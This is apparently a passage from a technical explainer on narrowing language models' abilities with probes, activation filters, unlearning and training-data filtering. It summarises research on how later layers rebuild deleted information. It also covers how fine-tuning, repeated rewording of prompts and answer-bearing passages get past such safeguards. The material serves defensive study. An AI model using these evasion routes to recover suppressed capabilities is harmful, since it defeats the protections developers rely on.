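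Accuracy on non-STEM questions fell to 5% or less, and below 1% on the humanities and social sciences. These scores are far below chance, so they reflect refusals rather than lost knowledge. For comparison, the researchers also changed the model's weights by setting a random tenth of them to zero, then fine-tuning with a penalty that kept part of one perceptron inactive on general text. In the 1B model, this lowered STEM accuracy by less than 1% and accuracy in every other category by more than 5%. It preserved far more STEM accuracy than the probe did, but was far less effective at restricting the other categories.

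The probe lowered STEM accuracy by 6.5% in the 3B model and 18% in the 1B model. Delcourt and colleagues don't specify whether these are percentage points or relative losses, which matters for comparing the two models if the smaller one started with a lower score.

| Model | STEM accuracy before | After, if percentage points | After, if relative |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 48% | 41.5% | 44.9% |
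| Llama 3.2 1B | 33% | 15.0% | 27.1% |

The relative reading fits better with the rest of the post. A loss of 18 percentage points from 33% would mean that the probe blocked more than half of the STEM questions the 1B model could answer, while the researchers report that their probes were over 90% accurate at the best layers. This isn't conclusive, because a probe with high overall accuracy can still misclassify many of the smaller group of questions. On either reading, the smaller model lost more. The training and test questions came from the same benchmark, so the experiment doesn't show how well the probe would recognise questions phrased in other ways.

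### What wrong decisions cost

Even a good detector can restrict many requests by mistake when most requests are in scope. Suppose the software company's assistant receives 1,000 in-scope requests and 100 out-of-scope ones, and its detector misclassifies 5% of each. The assistant restricts 50 in-scope requests and 95 out-of-scope ones, and lets the other 5 out-of-scope requests through. About a third of the 145 restrictions are therefore mistakes. If only 10 requests had been out of scope, more than 80% of the restrictions would have been mistakes.

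At the error rates in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, the probe for the language job would restrict 190 of the same 1,000 legitimate requests and miss 9 of 100 out-of-scope requests of new kinds. Fine-tuning would restrict 10 and miss 72. A company that mainly wants to keep its assistant on topic might reasonably prefer fine-tuning, while one worried about dangerous knowledge might accept the probe's false alarms.

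Users who keep trying will get more forbidden questions past the detector. If each rewording of a question had an independent 5% chance of passing, a user who tried 20 rewordings would have a 64% chance of getting at least one through. Real attempts aren't independent. A detector that catches one version of a question will probably catch similar ones, but an attacker can also learn from each failure.

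The harm from a false alarm depends on how the software handles flagged requests. If it refuses them all, 50 customers get no answer. If it lowers the rank instead, some of those customers still get a useful answer, especially if their question is easy. But they may get a wrong answer without knowing that the system has restricted the model, which could be worse than a refusal. Lowering the rank also takes more computation when the detector needs the full model's activations, because the software has to process the prompt again at the lower rank. Otherwise, attention will keep using what the full model computed for the earlier tokens.

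Neither form of enforcement affects the 5 requests that the detector misses, because those reach the unrestricted model. When a detector triggers the restriction, the lower rank applies only to requests that the software could have refused instead. The lower rank offers more protection as the default, with extra capacity only for users or tasks that the company has approved, because a missed request would then still reach a restricted model. This works only if the restricted model does the company's ordinary job well and little else, which the experiments have so far shown only for small models and a few school subjects.

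## How far in-scope and out-of-scope directions overlap

Every filter depends on some separation between the directions the job needs and those it doesn't. If medical and software questions used perpendicular directions, a filter could delete the medical ones and leave the software ones intact, but if they share directions, the deletion also damages the software company's assistant. The angles between the two sets give a first estimate of that damage.

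### Measuring overlap

Suppose in-scope work uses a direction $s$, and the filter deletes a direction $b$. If the angle between them has cosine $c$, the filter removes a fraction $c^2$ of the squared length of any signal along $s$. At a cosine of 0.3 the signal loses 9% of its squared length, and at 0.7 it loses 49%.

Two subspaces need several angles to describe how they lie relative to each other. The first *principal angle* is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. If the columns of $B_1$ and $B_2$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the two subspaces, the cosines of the principal angles are the singular values of $B_1^\top B_2$. The overlap score is the mean of their squares:

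$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\cos^2\theta_i = \frac{1}{k}\,\|B_1^\top B_2\|_F^2,$$

where $k$ is the dimension of the smaller subspace and $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 when one subspace contains the other. For example, let $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$ span one plane, and $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,0.6,0.8)$ another. The cosines are 1 and 0.6, so the overlap is $(1 + 0.36)/2 = 0.68$.

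A filter can completely erase some in-scope directions even when the average loss is small. If it deletes 10 dimensions that overlap by 0.5 with a 100-dimensional in-scope subspace, in-scope activations that vary equally in all 100 dimensions lose only 5% of their squared length on average. But that loss could come entirely from five erased directions.

The score should also be compared with the overlap expected by chance. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the larger subspace's dimension divided by the dimension of the whole space. In 4,096 dimensions, two random planes overlap by about 0.0005, and two random 2,000-dimensional subspaces by about 0.49. An overlap of 0.3 is therefore about 600 times chance for two planes but below chance for two 2,000-dimensional subspaces.

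### Why related concepts share directions

Models appear to represent more concepts than their activations have dimensions, so the concepts' directions can't all be perpendicular. Researchers call this *superposition*. The overlap can still be small enough that filtering out one concept barely affects another. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about $1/64$, so deleting one removes about 0.02% of the squared length of a signal along the other.

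Concepts that often occur together are a bigger problem. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that in small networks, features for such concepts tended to be perpendicular when there was room. Otherwise they tended to lie side by side, and some merged into a single feature. If an in-scope and an out-of-scope concept have merged, no choice of directions can separate them.

That early work treated overlap mainly as interference that a network has to keep small. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) found that overlap can also help networks that have to encode which words occur in passages of internet text. The networks arranged words by how often they occur together, so that the words in a passage reinforced one another.

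Suppose the company's hospital software includes a dosage calculator, and the model represents "dosage" and "poisoning" by directions with a cosine of 0.5. A later layer measures the activation along the dosage direction and passes on only the amount above 0.6. A text about poisoning alone gives a reading of 0.5, so the layer passes on nothing. A text about both gives 1.5, so the layer passes on 0.9.

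If a filter deletes the poisoning direction, the reading for the text about both poisoning and dosage falls to 0.75, and the layer passes on only 0.15. The filter removes 25% of the dosage direction's squared length but cuts the layer's output by 83%, so the overlap score can understate the damage when a model uses overlap in this way.

### Removing one behaviour changes others

Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, measured both overlap and side effects in six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their main test used five categories of request that a model might refuse, including requests for copyrighted material and requests involving deception. GPT-4 and Gemini generated 100 requests per category from the researchers' examples, and the researchers used 60 from each category to find the directions.

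The model received each request twice, once with an instruction to comply and once with an instruction to follow safety policies strictly. For each request, one last-token activation was subtracted from the other, and the differences were centred on their mean. PCA on such data finds directions along which the effect of the instructions varies from request to request.

Many of these directions might simply reflect the choice between refusing and complying, which all five categories share. The researchers therefore measured the model's *decision margin*, the log-probability of the answer "refuse" minus that of "comply". They deleted the two components whose scores correlated most with this margin, then took each category's top two remaining directions and compared the planes they span.

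To measure side effects, they deleted one category's plane from the activations and recorded how much the margin changed for held-out requests in every category. The table gives averages over the last 12 layers of the three smaller models. A change of 4 in the margin multiplies or divides the ratio of the two answers' probabilities by about 55.

| Model | Overlap between categories | Effect on target | Average effect on others | Largest effect on another | Effect of a random plane |
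|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.667 | 4.06 | 3.71 | 4.61 | 0.013 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.266 | 5.03 | 4.73 | 5.11 | 0.025 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.332 | 3.11 | 2.99 | 3.20 | 0.021 |

The average effect on the other categories was 91 to 96% of the effect on the target. In all three models, at least one other category was affected at least as much as the target. The shared decision signal did not account for all the overlap. Deleting it lowered the average overlap from 0.83 to 0.67 in Llama but raised it slightly in the other two models.

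Smaller edits were at best slightly more selective. At one layer of Gemma 2 9B, deleting one direction per category moved the target by 2.1 and the other categories by 1.2 on average. Deleting two moved them by 4.3 and 3.8, and deleting three by 4.2 and 5.1, so the third deletion increased only the side effects. In another test, the researchers deleted only part of the component along each direction, and the effects on the target and on other categories shrank together.

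### Why overlap is a poor predictor of side effects

Sharma and colleagues repeated the experiment with sycophancy, using statements about four school subjects and statements of opinion. These categories are closer to the subjects a developer might want to separate, but the test still measures whether a model agrees with the user, not what it knows. The table shows how much deleting each plane (columns) changed the margin between agreeing and disagreeing in Gemma 2 9B for each set of statements (rows).

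| Statements tested | Geography deleted | History deleted | Mathematics deleted | Science deleted | Opinion deleted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Geography | +1.29 | −2.57 | −3.73 | +0.14 | −7.55 |
| History | +1.01 | −3.06 | −3.84 | −0.20 | −7.82 |
| Mathematics | +1.41 | −2.48 | −3.72 | +0.25 | −7.41 |
| Science | +1.24 | −2.40 | −3.15 | +0.40 | −7.13 |
| Opinion | +2.31 | −1.69 | −2.27 | +1.72 | −8.28 |

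The history and science planes overlapped by 0.83. Deleting the history plane moved the margin for science by 2.40, while deleting the science plane moved the margin for history by only 0.20. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it can't explain this asymmetry. The opinion and geography planes had the lowest overlap of any pair, 0.24, but deleting the opinion plane still moved the margin for geography by 7.55.

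For the refusal categories, the correlation between overlap and side-effect size was 0.43 in Llama 3 8B, 0.16 in Gemma 2 9B and 0.21 in Mistral 7B. Even in Llama 3 8B, overlap accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in side effects. Among the larger models, the correlation was about 0.35 in Llama 3.3 70B and 0.21 in Gemma 3 27B, while Mistral Small 24B showed a different pattern.

Sharma and colleagues propose that side effects also depend on how close the deleted plane lies to the directions that track the model's decision. They found strong side effects mainly when both the overlap and this closeness were high. The role of closeness is less certain than their summary suggests, because they report the opposite relation in an appendix, where larger angles to the decision directions went with stronger side effects in several models.

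The experiment's design may also explain part of the pattern. The researchers deleted the decision-related directions before measuring overlap, but the planes they removed from the model still contained those directions. Removing such a plane can shift the model's general tendency to agree or refuse, whatever the subject. That would make most of the numbers within a column similar, as they are in the table.

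A developer can therefore use overlap as a warning that two abilities may interfere, but has to run the filtered model on in-scope work to estimate how much in-scope performance the filter removes.

### Dominant directions serve many purposes

Ponkshe and colleagues examined whether safety training has a subspace of its own, using five Llama and Qwen models with up to 7 billion parameters. Most of their experiments concern weights. They used SVD to find the leading directions of the difference between a base model's weights and those of its safety-trained version. They then fine-tuned the safety-trained model on mathematics problems and, separately, on harmful answers.

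Keeping only the part of the mathematics update that lay along the leading directions improved accuracy more than keeping an equally large part along random directions. Doing the same with the harmful update also caused more harm. Any change along the leading directions therefore seems to have a large effect, whatever its purpose.

In a second experiment, a fifth of the fine-tuning examples were harmful. The researchers deleted the leading safety directions from the resulting update to try to remove the harmful behavior and keep the mathematical ability, but accuracy fell along with harmfulness. Deleting the safety directions lowered accuracy more than deleting random directions did, and it reduced harmfulness at about the same rate.

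They also compared activations for 5,000 mathematics prompts with those for two sets of 5,000 harmful or toxic prompts. All three pairs of sets overlapped more than they would by chance. The two harmful sets did not always overlap more with each other than with the mathematics prompts, so the researchers found no sign of a region specific to harmful prompts.

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that safety is "not linearly separable" in language models, which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports. Two kinds of text can vary along the same leading directions and still have different averages along a direction with little variance, as in the PCA example. Smith and colleagues' linear probe separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly. Ponkshe and colleagues' overlap score also doesn't subtract the average activation, so anything that nearly all text has in common raises the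 score.

This result matters most for a retaining filter, which keeps the dominant directions of in-scope text. If out-of-scope text has much the same dominant directions, the filter will leave its activations largely unchanged. A removing filter could still target a narrower difference between the two kinds of text.

According to *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026), researchers expect the difficulty of unlearning to depend on where a model stores the unwanted knowledge and how much structure that knowledge shares with the rest of what the model knows. Michaud and colleagues tested the first factor by trying to narrow Llama 3.2 1B to predicting Python code. They deleted the neurons that seemed to matter least for that task. After a moderate amount of further training on Python, the model did no better than one with randomly chosen neurons deleted.

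So their method did not find a distinct set of Python neurons. They didn't test what else the narrowed models could do. A skill spread over thousands of neurons might also still occupy only a few directions. For instance, in an activation made of two numbers, the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ involves both numbers but is only one direction.

Training can also increase the separation. Michaud and colleagues gave their toy networks further training on the wanted task alone, with a penalty that pushed the weights of whole neurons towards zero:

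$$R = \sum_{g}\sqrt{\sum_{i \in g}\theta_i^2},$$

where $g$ runs over the neurons and $\theta_i$ over each neuron's weights. The network then did the task with fewer neurons, and a short period of retraining no longer recovered the unwanted task, however many neurons they had deleted. In the language model, the same penalty made neurons easier to delete but slightly worsened its predictions. By contrast, Rauba and colleagues' search for subject-specific blocks had to rely on whatever separation the model already had.

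### How the search for directions can go wrong

The directions a developer finds may differ from the ones the model uses. One cause is too little data. Suppose medical and software questions differ by a vector of length 1, and each of the 4,096 numbers in a measured difference also contains independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Averaged over $n$ pairs, the noise has an expected squared length of

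$$\frac{4096 \times 0.1^2}{n} = \frac{40.96}{n}.$$

With 60 pairs, the squared length of the estimation error is 0.68 times that of the true difference, so only $1/1.68$, or about 60%, of the estimated vector's squared length lies along the true difference. A filter that deletes the estimated direction leaves about 40% of the true difference's squared length and also removes unrelated information. With 1,000 pairs, about 96% of the estimated vector's squared length lies along the true difference. Larger differences need fewer examples, which may be why ProFS could lower GPT-2's toxicity with five pairs.

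*Bootstrap resampling* measures this instability without new data. The developer draws examples at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and finds the directions again. Sharma and colleagues did this for their refusal categories. The next table compares the overlap between repeated estimates of the same category with the average overlap between different categories at the same layer. The last column averages their results for eight other categories, whose requests come from published jailbreak collections.

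| Model | Same category, resampled | Different categories, generated for the study | Different categories, jailbreak collections |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.11 |

Sharma and colleagues call the subspaces stable because the resampled overlaps are at least 700 times what chance would give. Chance is too easy a standard, because in Mistral two estimates of the same category's plane were hardly more alike than the planes for two different categories, which makes it hard to match a plane to its category. Bootstrap samples also share many examples, so estimates from entirely new requests could agree even less.

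Adding more examples doesn't help if they all share the same flaw. Xenos and colleagues' vectors were skewed by topic, which shows that an accidental difference between two sets of text can dominate the result. Sharma and colleagues used the same two instructions for every category, so some of the overlap may reflect how the model handles those instructions.

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, generated short sentences stating the facts they wanted a model to forget. They found that leaving out unnecessary text, even if harmless, greatly reduced the damage unlearning did to other knowledge.

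Directions found from the developer's examples may also not work as well on real users' requests. Overlaps in Gemma and Mistral were much lower for the jailbreak collections than for the requests generated for the study, though the categories also differed. Side effects in Gemma were still about as large as the effects on the target, which is further evidence that overlap alone doesn't determine the size of side effects.

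Sondej and Yang found a similar problem across languages. They computed the weight change that would make Llama 3.2 1B forget that Paris is the capital of France, then compared it with the change for the same fact in other languages. The cosine similarity was 54% for German and 48% for Spanish, but only 16% for Russian and 4% for Portuguese. These figures are for weight changes, but they suggest that a filter built from English medical questions should also be tested on medical questions in the other languages its users speak.

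### When a successful intervention misleads

A developer might try to confirm a direction with *subspace activation patching*, which involves running the model on one text and replacing the part of its activation that lies in a chosen subspace with the corresponding part from another text. If the model's answer changes accordingly, the subspace seems to carry the relevant information. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) warns that this conclusion can be wrong, both for single directions and for larger subspaces.

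An activation with two numbers shows how this can happen. The first number is 1 for medical questions and $-1$ for software questions, but it has no effect on later layers. The second is always 0 in ordinary use, but changing it would affect later layers. Suppose the developer tests the direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The software question's activation is $(-1, 0)$, and patching in the medical question's component along that direction turns it into $(0, 1)$. The answer changes because the second number is now 1.

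The direction combines a number that the model ignores with one that carries no information, but the developer would conclude that it carries the subject of the question. A filter that removes this direction turns the medical activation $(1, 0)$ into $(0.5, -0.5)$ and the software activation into $(-0.5, 0.5)$. It disrupts both by pushing the second number to values it never takes in ordinary use. A search for the direction with the largest effect on the output could easily select such a combination.

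A direction can represent a genuine concept even if later layers ignore one of its components, particularly when the concept is spread across many parts of the model. To check, the developer can test each component separately. In the example, changing only the first number has no effect, and the second never varies with the subject, so neither could have carried the information. If one of them both tracked the subject and changed the answer, the direction would not be spurious.

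Comparing the chosen directions with random ones helps show whether an effect is specific to them, but it matters how the random ones are chosen. Deleting Sharma and colleagues' planes had 147 to 319 times the effect of deleting random planes. However, activations usually vary much more along some directions than others, so a random plane in thousands of dimensions may remove almost nothing the model computes. Ponkshe and colleagues added a stricter control by choosing at random among the singular vectors of the same weight change. A developer could similarly draw random directions from the leading components of the model's activations on ordinary text.

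The final check is to run the filter on examples that weren't used to find the directions, and to measure performance on in-scope tasks as well as the unwanted ability. Sharma and colleagues held out 20 requests per category for this. The software company's held-out set should include real customer questions, because prompts written by the same person as the originals are likely to share their accidental features.

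### Leaving shared directions out of the edit

The main remedy for overlap is to identify the shared directions first and protect them. Sondej and Yang developed the clearest version of this for unlearning, which changes the model's weights. They noticed that making a model forget "The capital of France is Paris" also made it forget "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly, measured by the similarity between the two weight changes. Both sentences depend on how the model handles capitals and countries in general, and an ordinary update damages this general ability along with the targeted fact.

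Their method, *collapse of irrelevant representations* (CIR), removes the common part before making the change. For a weight matrix, the usual update is a sum over tokens $\sum_t g_t a_t^\top$, where $a_t$ is the activation entering the matrix and $g_t$ is the training signal arriving at its output. CIR works as follows:

1. Collect the activations and training signals for the text that the model should forget.
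2. Find the mean and the leading principal components of each. These mostly capture what the sentences have in common.
3. Project out the mean and 24 components from the activations, and the mean and 36 components from the training signals.
4. Compute the update from what remains, and repeat the analysis after each pass through the text.

In symbols, the update becomes

$$\Delta W = \sum_t (P_g\,g_t)(P_a\,a_t)^\top,$$

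where $P_a$ and $P_g$ carry out the projections. Each update therefore leaves the matrix's response to the 24 protected activation components unchanged. The projection acts only on the calculation of the update, so the finished model runs without a filter and its activations keep their shared directions.

Sondej and Yang first tried to protect knowledge by masking individual weights. In one example, the damage to another fact was still 33% of the intended effect. Masking whole rows and columns reduced that to 5%. They found that projecting out principal components worked better still, because a single row or column can help represent many concepts.

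CIR was tested on Llama 3.1 8B with questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity. Deletion stopped when the model's prediction error on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%. The model was then fine-tuned on other facts from the same field to see whether the deleted knowledge returned. On the biology questions, the drop in accuracy that remained after fine-tuning was 80 times as large as with the best earlier method, and on the cybersecurity questions it was 30 times as large.

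The ratios are so large partly because the earlier methods had almost no effect. They had a limit of 3% rather than 0.1%, and at 0.1% none lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. CIR did better when the researchers trained the model on harmless text at the same time. Without that training, accuracy after the attack was 51% in biology and 41% in cybersecurity, well above the 25% expected from guessing.

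CIR assumes that common directions are irrelevant to what the model should forget. This is reasonable for specific facts, but Sondej and Yang point out that it may fail for tendencies such as deceptiveness, whose representations can be common across many texts. A successor, *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026), covers two tendencies, sycophancy and encouraging cruelty to animals. It uses harmless examples that closely match the unwanted ones, and temporarily trains the model to show the unwanted behaviour so that the update targets the right representations.

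RepSelect shrinks the shared directions instead of deleting them. Of the 512 directions it considers, it shrinks the strongest most and leaves the weakest unchanged. Across three models and five datasets, it reduced the probability of unwanted answers after fine-tuning attacks by 4 to 40 times as much as the best competing method. MMLU scores stayed within 1 to 2% of the original.

Sondej and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 8B, the 50 leading directions of the hazardous biology text accounted for 36% of the variance in ordinary biology text. The top directions corresponded to common English words and broad terms such as "virus" and "RNA", while the lower-ranked ones responded to more specialised content.

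The hazardous text varied about four times as much as the ordinary text along the top directions, but only about 1.3 times as much along the bottom ones. By that ratio, the top directions are more specific to hazardous text, so protecting them may preserve some of what the developer wanted to remove.

The same trade-off applies to an activation filter that protects shared directions. Suppose the out-of-scope direction is $(0.6, 0.8)$ and in-scope work uses $(1, 0)$. Deleting the out-of-scope direction removes 36% of the in-scope signal's squared length. If the developer first subtracts the part of the out-of-scope direction that lies along $(1, 0)$, the filter deletes only $(0, 1)$. This leaves the in-scope signal intact, but 36% of the out-of-scope signal's squared length remains. SPLINCE can preserve the in-scope signal and remove the out-of-scope signal in a case like this, but it has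 to change the activations more.

For one pair of refusal categories, Sharma and colleagues tried to protect the shared directions by deleting only those that the pair didn't share. This weakened the filter without making it more selective. In Gemma 2 9B, the effect on the target fell from 3.26 to 1.14, and the largest effect on another category fell from 3.33 to 1.19. In Llama 3 8B, the same measures fell from 2.20 to 0.29 and from 2.50 to 0.41. The deleted directions could still overlap with the other three categories, because the researchers had spared only the directions shared by the pair.

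CIR and RepSelect may do better because they target individual facts and because the finished model keeps all its directions. Their results point to a different problem for a PCA filter that retains only the leading components. If the details of particular facts lie mostly in low-variance directions, the filter will remove many out-of-scope facts, but it may also remove the software company's own rare error codes.

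## Whether a suppressed capability stays suppressed

Suppose the software company's filter works at launch, so the assistant answers questions about the software and fails questions about medicine. The medical ability may still return without anyone trying to recover it. Later layers can compensate for what the filter removed or rebuild it from traces the filter missed, and routine fine-tuning can undo the suppression.

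### How later layers compensate

Researchers discovered this compensation while studying which parts of a model matter. They *ablated* a part, for instance by replacing its output with its output on an unrelated text, and measured how much the model's prediction changed. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) ablated whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts about facts such as which sport an athlete played. After an attention layer was ablated, a later attention layer often did more to raise the score of the model's preferred answer. Some late perceptrons, which normally lower that score, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

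Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same pattern when they ablated single attention heads in models of several families and sizes. The repair was generally incomplete, but it varied greatly between tokens and sometimes exceeded the original loss. They attributed possibly 30% of it to the normalisation step just before the model scores the next token.

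Normalisation affects projections too. Suppose normalisation divides the activation $(3, 4)$ by its length, 5, to give $(0.6, 0.8)$. If a filter first deletes the first coordinate, the length falls to 4 and normalisation gives $(0, 1)$. The second coordinate is now a quarter larger than it would be without the filter, so if it carries a trace of the out-of-scope ability, later layers receive a stronger trace.

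The term "self-repair" suggests spare parts that switch on after damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue instead that ablation ends an opposition that was there all along. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers varied the strength $\lambda$ of those neurons' signal from 1, its normal value, to $-1$, its value for the opposite verdict. The contribution of most later directions then followed a straight line:

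$$E(\lambda) = a + \gamma\lambda.$$

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later directions, and 52 had a reliably negative $\gamma$, meaning they pushed against the neurons' signal in the intact model. Suppose a neuron adds 5 to the right answer's score and a later one subtracts 2 in response. Deleting the first neuron also ends the subtraction, so the score falls by 3 rather than 5. Any other route to the answer now meets less opposition, even though the model has gained no new knowledge. The tested directions were tied to words for truth and falsehood, so the share of opposing directions may differ elsewhere.

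These figures can't be used to predict how much of a filtered ability will return, because the studies removed the contribution of one part of a model, whereas a filter removes a direction from the combined output of the earlier layers. Compensation can still mislead a developer who looks for important directions by deleting each one and checking whether the model's answers change. If later layers offset the deletion, an important direction will look unimportant.

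### How deleted information comes back

A model may hold the same information in several directions. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives the example of an activation $(y, y)$, which stores one value twice. If a probe reads only the first number, deleting that number leaves $(0, y)$. The old probe then fails, but a new one can read the second number.

In small models trained on tasks such as tracking nested brackets, Jiang deleted the direction a probe had found, then trained a new probe on what remained. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within two percentage points of the original's. Punglia and colleagues' new probes recovered languages in the same way. Deleting directions until no linear probe beat chance had a much larger effect on behaviour. Two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their task accuracy, while deleting as many random directions reduced it by less than 3%.

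Complete linear erasure at one layer may not last until the next. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) used LEACE to erase a numerical property of the input. After the next block's attention step, a linear probe explained 90.9% of the property's variance, compared with 91.2% in the untouched model. LEACE removes only information that a linear probe can recover, so the attention step probably rebuilt the property from what was left. The model processes astronomical data, so a language model may behave differently.

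The evidence from language models also points to partial recovery. In *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), deleting a concept's direction at the single most effective layer never suppressed the concept completely. In the cases the paper classes as improved, an average of 32.8% of the concept's separation remained at the final layer. The deepest location was the most effective in 40 of 42 cases. The paper notes that a late deletion leaves the model fewer layers in which to rebuild the concept before the measurement, which could by itself explain this result. But by the time a late filter acts, earlier layers may already have used the concept and written the result along other directions.

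Whether suppression lasts also depends on how many directions are deleted. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) tests Ouro, a model that runs the same layers several times in a row. Deleting one concept's direction during the second pass changed none of its 42 answers, because later passes recomputed the concept. Deleting ten directions left only 6 answers unchanged. But those ten directions best reconstructed the model's state, so deleting them would presumably damage in-scope work too.

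A model can also recover through the text it writes, since each new token becomes part of its input. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models towards unrelated subjects while the models answered questions. In 3.8% of its responses, Llama 3.3 70B broke off, wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a better answer, even though the steering continued. Four smaller models did so less than 1% of the time. Telling the Llama model to watch for drift raised its rate to 14.8%.

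Without steering, the same model corrected itself 7 to 13.5% of the time when the researchers gave it an off-topic opening, so the text itself seems to trigger much of the correction. McKenzie and colleagues added directions rather than deleting them, and a model can't recover facts it no longer computes by rereading its own text. But if a filter only disrupts the start of an answer, a test that stops after one token will overstate the filter's strength.

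### What further training restores

The software company may want to fine-tune its assistant whenever it releases new documentation. EleutherAI reports that researchers have consistently needed no more than several hundred steps of fine-tuning to undo earlier safeguards built into finished models. The training text doesn't have to concern the suppressed subject. When EleutherAI used Circuit Breakers to suppress knowledge relevant to biological weapons, fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid the protection.

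*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) measures how much text it takes to restore an ability. Rathi and Radford used RMU to suppress medical knowledge in a trained model, and compared that model with others trained from the start on data with medical content filtered out. They then fine-tuned each model on medical articles until it predicted such text as well as an unrestricted model did. The table gives results for models with 1.8 billion parameters.

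| How the researchers restricted the model | Tokens needed to restore medicine, relative to RMU |
|---|---:|
| RMU after training | 1 |
| Leaving medical documents out of training | 1.5 |
| Showing medical words but not training the model to predict them | 3 |
| Replacing medical words with a placeholder | 13 |

The RMU model started with much worse predictions on medical text than the others, but improved sharply almost immediately. This suggests that much of its medical knowledge had survived. As models grew, the amount of fine-tuning needed to recover the suppressed capability fell as a share of the original training, and it fell fastest for RMU.

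### Fine-tuning a filtered model

Of these methods, RMU and Circuit Breakers are the most similar to an activation filter, because both change a model's weights so that unwanted text produces scrambled activations. But if a filter is separate from the weights, switching it off restores the ability without any medical text or training. The amount of text and training needed to relearn the ability is therefore informative only if the filter stays on during fine-tuning or the developer has merged it into the weights.

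A merged filter is easier to undo. Let $W$ be a matrix that writes to the residual stream, and let $\Delta W$ be the change that fine-tuning makes to it. After the developer merges the filter, fine-tuning produces

$$(I - BB^\top)W + \Delta W,$$

and nothing prevents $\Delta W$ from writing along the deleted directions again. If the filter still runs separately, later layers receive

$$(I - BB^\top)(W + \Delta W)x,$$

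which has no component along those directions, whatever $\Delta W$ is. Training can still move the ability into other directions or teach later layers to read the traces that get through. A separate filter keeps its directions blocked throughout fine-tuning, but the ability may return by another route.

The relearning results for RMU and Circuit Breakers therefore apply most directly to merged filters. They are only a rough guide even there, because neither method is a projection, and a projection might be easier or harder to undo.

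A developer could also fine-tune the model with the filter off and reattach it afterwards. The filter's stored directions might then miss part of the concept, because training can change how the model represents it. *Geometric Evolution Maps* raises a similar problem within a single model, where deleting a concept at one layer shifts the activations from which a later layer's direction was estimated. Recomputing the directions after each update is safer.

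As for deliberate evasion, Rauba and colleagues caution that adaptive prompting or later fine-tuning may recover suppressed abilities.

### Removing knowledge before training

Fine-tuning can't restore medical knowledge to a model that never learned medicine, so it has to teach the subject. EleutherAI tested whether filtering training data could keep a model from learning knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a keyword list, or 8 to 9% of the documents. A less strict version used a classifier to readmit some of the flagged documents in the last stage of training. EleutherAI then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens.

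Models trained on data screened to remove a subject scored around chance on fill-in-the-blank questions about it, with no apparent loss elsewhere. They resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training could resist. The screening took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

EleutherAI points out that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is not much for someone who already has the computers and expertise. Suitable text may be harder to obtain. The WMDP datasets and tests, which cover less dangerous stand-ins for the real knowledge, cost more than $200,000 to create.

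Data filtering also can't stop a model from using information in its prompt. When EleutherAI supplied a passage containing the answer, the models trained on filtered data answered well. Adding Circuit Breakers prevented this, but no combination of the defenses withstood both fine-tuning and a passage with the answer. An activation filter might help, because it also acts on the activations the passage produces, but this depends on whether it blocks the subject or only the stored facts. Such protection would matter for an assistant that can search the web.

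Rathi and Radford wanted to remove a model's knowledge of medicine while keeping its knowledge of biology. They filtered individual tokens from the training data because a harmless document can contain a few words of unwanted material, and models can learn from them. They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. When they removed whole documents instead, the equivalent unfiltered model used about one-thirtieth of the compute. Both methods worked better on larger models.

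The largest token-filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions and slightly worse than the unfiltered model on biology. Another language model graded their written answers to health questions as roughly three to four times less relevant and coherent than the unfiltered model's, and 10 to 20 times less correct.

Token filtering also made it easier to teach a model to refuse. After the same refusal training, the model with placeholders refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it didn't refuse other requests notably more often. Rathi and Radford suspect that the model with placeholders learned to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones. It was much worse at telling areas of medicine apart, so this wouldn't help a developer who wanted a model to answer neurology questions but refuse ones about infectious diseases.

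Rathi and Radford drew on activation research to build their data filter. They used 600 medical entries from a Gemma Scope SAE to label example tokens, then trained a much smaller classifier on those labels to screen the full training data, because running the SAE on all of it would have taken too much compute.

### What a filter offers in return

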